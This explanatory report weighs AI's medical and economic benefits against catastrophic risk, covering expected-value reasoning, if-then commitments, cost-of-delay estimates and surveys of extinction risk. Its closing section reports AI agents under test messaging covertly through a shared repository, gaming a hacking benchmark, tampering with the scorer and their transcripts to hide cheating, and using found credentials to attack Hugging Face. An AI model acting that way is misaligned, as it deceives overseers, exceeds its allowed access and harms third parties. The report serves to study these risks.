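# Weighing the Benefits of Advanced AI Against Its Catastrophic Risks

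## The decision and the two approaches to it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) offers large benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, but it also carries a risk of catastrophe. A model that helps a laboratory design a drug can also help an attacker build a weapon. AI companies and the governments that oversee them therefore have to decide how much risk to accept for how much gain. Some people believe the benefits are so large that they should settle most of these decisions. Others believe that even a small chance of an irreversible disaster justifies setting limits in advance that no later benefit may override.

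A hypothetical company has finished training a model stronger than any it has sold. Medical researchers who tried the model expect it to take years off the search for some treatments. The company's tests show that the model can also guide a person with little training through several steps of making a biological weapon. Engineers have built filters that block most such requests, but they cannot show that the filters would stop a determined attacker. A competitor is a few months behind, and the board has to decide what to do with the model.

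The case is invented, but real ones resemble it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from hardly being able to write a working line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI.

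### Terms

A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The model's skill in biology is one example. Another is skill in finding software flaws, which helps owners repair their programs and intruders break into them.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. It includes existential risk, the chance of harm that would end humanity or its future. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets a lower bar. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing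 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An attack that killed 60 people could meet this test, but most of the debate concerns far larger disasters.

Expected value is the average result of a choice over all its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that releasing the model would save 20,000 lives through earlier treatments, and that it would also create a probability *p* of an attack that kills 10 million people. Counted in lives, the expected value of release is:

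20,000 − (*p* × 10,000,000)

The benefit equals the expected harm when *p* is 1 in 500. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the expected death toll from the attack is 1,000 and release looks worthwhile, but at 1 in 100 the expected toll is 100,000 and release looks reckless. The attack is a tail risk, meaning an outcome of low or unknown probability whose harm is so large that it can dominate a decision. The board may know the medical benefit fairly well and still not know whether to release, because the answer depends on *p*, which laboratory tests do not measure.

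Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating this probability as fixed, as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice". The risk depends on how carefully developers train a model and what safeguards they add, so they have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. In the example, better filters would lower *p*. Amodei accepts that some risk would remain, and the board would still have to judge whether it was small enough.

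The board also has to choose what to compare the model with. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, while absolute risk is the total. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, a release adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this comparison to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. It proposes the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for releases well below them.

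Marginal risk accumulates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially. If each new model raises the existing risk by 10%, 25 releases multiply that risk almost elevenfold, though each increase looks small. SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It exempts information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model trained for general use), so earlier AI models do not raise the baseline for that exemption.

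### The steps of risk management

Organisations in many industries manage risk through a common sequence of steps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the version in the international standard ISO 31000. Applied to the example, it looks like this:

1. Plan. The board decides what the model is for and writes down how much risk it will accept.
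2. Identify. Staff list what could go wrong, including misuse that the company never intended.
3. Estimate. They work out how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Evaluate. The board compares the estimates with the limits it wrote down at the start.
5. Treat. If the risk is too high, engineers add safeguards and staff estimate the risk again.
6. Monitor. After release, the company watches how people use the model and responds if the risk turns out to be higher than it thought.

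Estimation is currently a weak point. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. They also find no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

The sequence already includes a little precommitment, since the board sets its limits before it sees the results. The definition of risk determines whether the sequence also includes benefits. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses, so a board could record faster medical research in the same assessment as the weapon. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because protecting human life is the main objective in their field. Someone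 who puts the benefits first would answer that people also die when a cure comes late, and that an assessment limited to the harm a product does omits those deaths.

### The benefits-first view

The benefits-first view is that the expected gains from AI, and the losses from delaying them, should dominate risk-management decisions. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He considers medicine to be in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he expects AI to prevent deaths from causes ranging from car crashes to pandemics. He calls preventing such an AI from existing, and so letting those people die, "a form of murder".

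The strongest version of the argument against delay is that disease kills people every year, and a technology that arrives later saves fewer of them. These deaths are easy to overlook because the public can see the victims of a model that a regulator approved, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had come two years sooner. Andreessen adds that most of the benefit of a new technology goes to society rather than its developer. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. If that figure is right, a company that considers only its own profit will undervalue a release. Andreessen also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates, so slowing AI would slow the remedies too.

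Nordhaus's 2% figure describes only gains. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI also fall on third parties, which may leave companies with too little reason to prevent them. A company could therefore undervalue both the good and the damage its model does to other people, and the 2% figure does not show which error is larger.

Andreessen goes further than the view requires. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), his list of bad ideas includes "existential risk", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which favours preventing a grave harm even when the evidence for it is uncertain. A more moderate supporter could keep ordinary risk management but give the benefits more weight.

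### The precommitment view

On the precommitment view, a small chance of catastrophe justifies setting rules in advance that later benefits may not override. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described a practical form of it, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment is a promise to stop work if a model reaches a specified capability without specified safeguards in place. Suppose the board had made such a promise about weapons advice, and the model had reached the specified capability. Because the filters are not reliable enough, the company would have to hold the model back, however many treatments it might speed up.

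The first reason to decide this way is that some harms are irreversible. A company that holds back a model by mistake loses some months of benefit and can release it later, but it cannot undo an epidemic caused by a model it should not have released. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The second reason is that the probability of an attack is hard to estimate. In the calculation above, an error by a factor of 100 in that probability reverses the answer, and an error that large is quite possible for an event that has never happened.

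The result of the weighing also depends on who does it and when. By the day of release, the company has spent its money and a competitor is close behind. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Directors in that position have a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable, so supporters of a limit want it set earlier.

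Benefits still count in this view. Karnofsky accepts that whether any commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and he assumes for his example a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He also argues that people who doubt the danger can agree to such a rule, since it would require little of them beyond testing if the dangerous capability never appeared. People weigh the benefits and risks when they write the rule, and they don't do so again when a particular model is ready. A critic would object that whoever wrote the rule could not have known how valuable that model would be.

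### Weight and procedure

These views combine answers to two independent questions, though people in the debate tend to treat them as opposites. The first question is how much weight benefits should get against catastrophic risk. The second is whether to decide by a fixed rule or by case-by-case weighing, which means comparing the benefits and risks of each training run or release when it comes up.

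Andreessen's position works as a fixed rule in favour of release, as rigid as any if-then commitment. If every deceleration causes deaths and amounts to killing, then no finding about a particular model could justify a delay, and the board would not need a risk estimate.

Others reach a permissive policy by judging the evidence in each case. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks) because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. They advise policymakers not to act on speculative figures. They base this advice on doubt about the numbers, not on the size of the benefits, but someone who wants the benefits soon could adopt the same policy and allow each release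 unless there is evidence of serious harm. An essay in Lawfare replies that regulators in other fields have also struggled to put exact numbers on risks, and treats waiting for precise figures as an extreme position.

On the cautious side, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, wants a fixed rule. Its 2025 statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably.

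Amodei also gives catastrophic risk great weight but leaves more to judgement. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a forecast Andreessen might share, but still concludes that companies must slow down. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In that passage, he gives no test for when this condition would be met. He also proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would replace some of this judgement with rules.

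| | Fixed rule | Case-by-case weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits get more weight | Never slow AI down (Andreessen) | Allow each release unless evidence shows serious harm (a possible position, close to the policy of Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Catastrophic risk gets more weight | No release without stated safeguards (Karnofsky); no superintelligence until two conditions hold (Future of Life Institute) | Slow down now, and stop if safety comes to look impossible (Amodei) |

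Real policies often mix the two procedures. Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, specified the capability levels that called for a response but let the company choose safeguards case by case. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, argues that a company's safety practices can influence public policy even when its commitments are not "ironclad".

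### The choices open to the decision-maker

The board has more choices than release and refusal. It can:

- Proceed, and release the model as it is. This is easiest to defend when the marginal risk is small.
- Proceed with safeguards, such as filters and monitoring for misuse.
- Restrict access to users it has checked. In the example, medical laboratories could have the model while the general public could not, which would keep much of the benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study a related case, Anthropic's release of its Mythos Preview model, and compares a public release with one that reaches defenders first. The defenders' gain in that analysis comes from being ahead of the attackers. A stronger model in everyone's hands does not produce it.
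- Slow down the development of the next models. Amodei's term for this is pacing: deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.
- Wait for a condition, for example until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the filters.
- Stop work on the model, or withdraw it if it is already on the market.

The company can combine these. It could give the model to a few laboratories now and make wider release wait for the outside testers.

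Some choices are much easier to reverse than others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model offered through its own service, but cannot effectively withdraw weights after publishing them. A provider can also end a delay whenever it likes, but that doesn't help patients who died in the meantime.

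## Estimating the benefits and the cost of delay

If the board holds its model back, some patients may die whom an earlier release would have saved. The number depends on how much the model can do for medicine and how much later the treatments would arrive. People who put the benefits first expect it to be very large, mainly because of what they think much stronger AI could do.

### Forecasts of the benefits

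In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that such AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a huge supply of talent could raise the rate of discovery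 at least tenfold. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

He then lists what might follow, including a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make the list, and the cancer figure looks high even on his own premises. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, 100 years of progress would cut them by 87%. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the historical rate.

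Amodei is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on governments and institutions. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, which would make an economy about six times as large in a decade. Several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late 20th century.

Andreessen makes a broader argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm a16z published in 2023. He argues that human intelligence produced the science, medicine and industry that raised living standards, so a technology that adds to intelligence should improve all of them further. He thinks AI may cause the largest economic boom in history, and he calls its development and spread a moral obligation. Even if he is right, the board still doesn't know how much would be lost by waiting six months.

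### Calculating the cost of delay

The cost of delay is the benefit people lose because a technology arrives later. It is usually much smaller than the technology's whole benefit. If treatments developed with AI would save 6 million lives a year and they arrive six months late, about 3 million people die who would have lived, but later patients still get the treatments.

The calculation multiplies a few numbers. The example below assumes that every leading developer waits six months.

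1. Start with yearly deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide, which is about 62 million a year.
2. Multiply by the share of deaths that AI-developed treatments would prevent once they were in wide use. This share should leave out deaths that ordinary research would have prevented by then anyway. At 10%, the treatments save 6.2 million lives a year.
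3. Multiply by the delay in years. Half a year gives 3.1 million.
4. Multiply by the part of the delay that reaches patients. If models that come six months late make treatments only three months late, this part is one half, and the result is 1.55 million.
5. Discount for time, if at all. Suppose the treatments are ten years away. At 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, a life saved in ten years counts for 0.74 of a life saved today. The cost of delay is then about 1.15 million lives.

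Discounting lives is controversial, since a death ten years from now is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. In this example, discounting changes the estimate by only about a quarter. The share of deaths AI would prevent and how much of the delay reaches patients matter far more, and nobody has measured either.

| Six-month delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 1% | 10% | 50% |
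| Part of the delay that reaches patients | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Lives lost, undiscounted | 31,000 | 1.55 million | 15.5 million |
| Lives lost, discounted at 3% over ten years | 23,000 | 1.15 million | 11.5 million |

The high estimate is 500 times the low one, and this kind of uncertainty is also what makes the probability of an attack so hard to use. Anyone who tells policymakers to ignore speculative probabilities of disaster should be equally wary of speculative estimates of how many people a delay would kill.

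A count of lives also doesn't measure how much life each person gains. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, while a vaccine can give a child many decades. Counting years of life would capture this difference.

Economists can combine gains in income and health into a single measure. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Slowing science therefore generally means losing large benefits. But this estimate is an average across all science, and one AI model could contribute far more or far less.

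### Benefits measured so far

Trials of existing tools give firmer evidence than forecasts do. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the best evidence that AI helps doctors spot disease in images or during procedures comes from breast screening and colonoscopy.

In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, described in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

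Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

This last difference could be chance. The AI group had 82 interval cancers to the control group's 93, a rate 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse. It did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 12% difference to AI.

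According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have harmed the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers the gain genuine because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These results count cancers rather than deaths, so they don't show how many lives the software saves. The clearest saving is in labour, since an interim analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

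AI has also improved hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's model can give an extra day of warning. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in the 2025 season, when three storms reached Category 5. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* describes the model as a key part of that year's unusually good forecasts.

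Outside checks support the company. Using data from a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026, the model had predicted storm tracks better than the Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The difference can matter a great deal to a town because it can mean an earlier warning, though a warning saves lives only if people hear it and can leave. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle.

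### When a late model makes the benefit late

A delay to the most advanced models would not have held up the Swedish trial. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara, a specialised product for reading breast images. The trial recruited its first women in April 2021 but did not publish its full results until January 2026, partly because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. Hospitals could adopt such software widely even if every leading AI company paused work on more advanced models. Forecasters could also keep using DeepMind's open-source cyclone model. These benefits depend on wider use of existing AI, so many of them would continue during a delay. Andreessen overlooks this when he claims that any deceleration leads to deaths.

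Amodei's forecast depends on stronger models. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would choose and direct experiments and invent new methods, not just analyse data. If this requires the next generation of models, slowing their development would also slow the research.

The research then has to pass through laboratories, trials and factories. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. A long process does not by itself make a delay less harmful. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, a drug discovered six months late reaches patients six months late, whether its trials take two years or eight.

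Amodei expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that it will overload regulators unless they reform. If trials already have a backlog, earlier discoveries only lengthen it, and patients lose little when a model is delayed. A legislator could then save more lives by expanding trial capacity, or by letting regulators accept reliable simulations in place of some animal tests, than by speeding up the model's release.

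Clinical trials may become less of a bottleneck. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and researchers need large studies to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked clearly, in nine months. If AI produces drugs that work as clearly, a delay to the AI model will delay patients' treatment by more than it would with today's slower trials.

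A delay by the board alone may harm patients less than a delay by the whole industry. Its competitor is a few months behind. If the competitor releases an equally useful model after three months, patients lose at most three months even if the board waits for six. A director who argues that the release adds little danger because the competitor will soon release a similar model also has to accept that the release adds less benefit.

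### Who receives the benefits

The 62 million deaths in the calculation are worldwide, and new treatments may not reach everyone. Amodei guesses that about half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, given a huge effort by governments and charities. If only half the people who need the treatments get them, the middle estimate above falls from 1.15 million lives to about 580,000.

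Andreessen expects markets to spread the benefits of AI. He argues that the seller of a technology makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everybody can afford it, as happened with radios and mobile phones. His best evidence in the a16z essay is that companies already offered advanced chatbots for free in 2023. The argument works well for software, but medical care also needs staff, clinics and supplies. Andreessen also names health care among the sectors most resistant to new technology.

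Amodei points out that many existing treatments haven't reached everyone who needs them. More money for delivery could prevent some deaths now, without a stronger AI model. AI might also help with delivery, for example by planning vaccination campaigns or helping to develop a malaria vaccine that people need only once.

### Protection against other catastrophes

AI might also lower the risk of other disasters, so delaying it might leave people exposed to them for longer. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Andreessen wants governments to use AI for biological defence, and similar arguments apply to defence against cyberattacks. Amodei says faster drug approval could help in a pandemic.

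McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe but also prolongs the danger from technologies such as synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low.

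The value of the extra time also depends on how people use it. Suppose the other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would remove them. A one-year delay then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The delay is clearly worthwhile on this measure if researchers use the year to cut the risk from AI from 5% to 4%, but it raises the total risk if they cut it only to 4.95%.

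Pandemics are a difficult example for the benefits-first view because AI could help people make biological weapons as well as defend against them. Clancy argues that these weapons have been hard to make mainly because the research takes specialist skill, and that language models could lower this barrier. He also considers the possibility that AI will eventually remove the threat of such weapons. People are safer if the defences arrive before the new weapons, but speeding up science in general could bring the weapons first.

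There is still an argument for speed. Clancy describes a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. In that model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous but can shorten the dangerous period enough to reduce the total risk. Faster growth helps only if societies do spend their new wealth on safety.

### Whether people can recover what a delay costs

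Supporters of precommitment answer that delay postpones the benefits, while extinction is permanent. On this view, even millions of deaths caused by delay would be a reason to keep the delay short, but not to accept a serious risk of extinction.

One argument against delay is that people who die in the meantime never receive the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Refusing the operation is not safe either, because the disease will kill the patient. If only people alive today count, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often the better choice in his timing model.

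The answer changes if future generations count. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Some people would die because of a delay, but extinction would also prevent all later lives. Much of the disagreement about whether benefits are recoverable is therefore about whose losses to include.

Even people who care only about those now alive can reject the case for speeding up AI. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. Such a catastrophe would also kill patients waiting for a cure, so they too have reason to ask how likely it is.

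## Estimating the chance of catastrophe

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale this debate is about, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. The figures people quote come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters and individual experts. They range from less than 1% to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

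The best-known figures come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

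| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Respondents who read about loss of control still gave a median twice as high, perhaps because a specific cause makes the danger easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, which may exaggerate the difference between the medians. The means differ by only about three percentage points.

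The mean is far above the median in every version of the question because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the most general version ran from 0% to 70%. A regulator who multiplied the harm by the mean instead of the median would get an expected loss three times as large.

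Some researchers object to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey's estimates of risk would be too high.

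The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So committed worriers probably didn't produce the result, though this doesn't make 5% accurate. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can change answers enormously, and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

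Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a nearly identical question, with an average of 50.5% before the event. That average is probably high in large part because people who attend such events are already worried.

Kauk put the survey's most general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A regulator should therefore not count their similar answers as independent evidence.

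### Forecasting panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants were subject specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. These figures exclude disempowerment, so they should be lower than the survey's even if the same people had answered both.

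We can't tell which group to believe from the participants' accuracy so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Someone who predicts the next three years well may also be no better than others at predicting the rest of the century. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope that questions resolving by 2030 will show whether the best medium-term forecasters hold different views on existential risk.

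Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, are close to those of the specialists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that the site's mean forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to study them.

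### Personal statements in 2026

Several researchers at or close to the leading companies gave much higher figures in 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in November by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people cannot stop them. His definition does not require extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He considers a takeover within those three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

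A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon and agreed with Coxon's warning. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists Hubinger's estimate with two higher ones, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

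| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, if development continues at full speed | Takeover | Three years | About 50% |
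| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Extinction | Three years | 70% |

The meaning of these numbers depends on the period they cover. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over three years would mean about 21% a year, 10% over ten years about 1% a year, and 3% between 2022 and 2100 about 0.04% a year. The risk is unlikely to be constant, and Christiano expects much of it to come after the next twelve months. But two people who both say "10%" may disagree by a factor of ten if one means per year and the other per decade.

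The highest figures are also conditional. Williams's 70% applies if nobody regulates or slows AI, so a successful slowdown would not prove him wrong. People who publicly give such estimates are not a random sample of their profession, though they may know about unreleased models that most survey respondents have never seen.

These numbers are estimates of the risk from all AI development, so none of them is the *p* in the board's calculation, which is the risk that its own release adds. They are more useful to a legislator writing rules for the whole industry.

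### Step risk and state risk

A legislator also needs to know when the danger arises. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. Step risk comes from a transition, which in AI means that each gain in capability is dangerous, however long developers take to reach it. State risk comes from staying in a dangerous situation, so every month at a given level of capability adds to the risk.

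A new model escaping control during training is a step risk, while repeated attempts to get past the filters on a released model are a state risk. Christiano worries about both kinds of risk. He thinks developers could lose control at some point in a rapid series of improvements, and he fears that someone would steal a powerful model while its developer was delaying its release. Constantin reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

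Suppose there are *n* more capability gains, each with a probability *s* of catastrophe, and that they take *m* months in total, each with a probability *r*. If these risks are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ × (1 − *r*)ᵐ

The table uses invented numbers, with five capability gains and a state risk of 0.1% a month.

| Pace | Risk per capability gain | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One gain every 6 months | 2% | 12.3% |
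| One gain every 12 months, extra time wasted | 2% | 14.9% |
| One gain every 12 months, extra time used for safety work | 1% | 10.4% |

In this example, slowing down doubles the months of exposure, so it reduces the total risk only if the extra time lowers the risk per gain from 2% to below about 1.4%. If nearly all the risk is state risk, a delay mostly prolongs the danger, unless people use the time to lower the monthly risk with better security or defences.

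### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The results are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

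The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found that they shared a software repository and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

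Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so many worked together to hide the cheating. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scorer and alter their own transcripts.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that one agent found Hugging Face credentials and later designed a malicious upload that made the company's server share unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents were using it within hours, and about 700 eventually joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They rarely seemed to be trying to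 deceive people.

Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. It also left out a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

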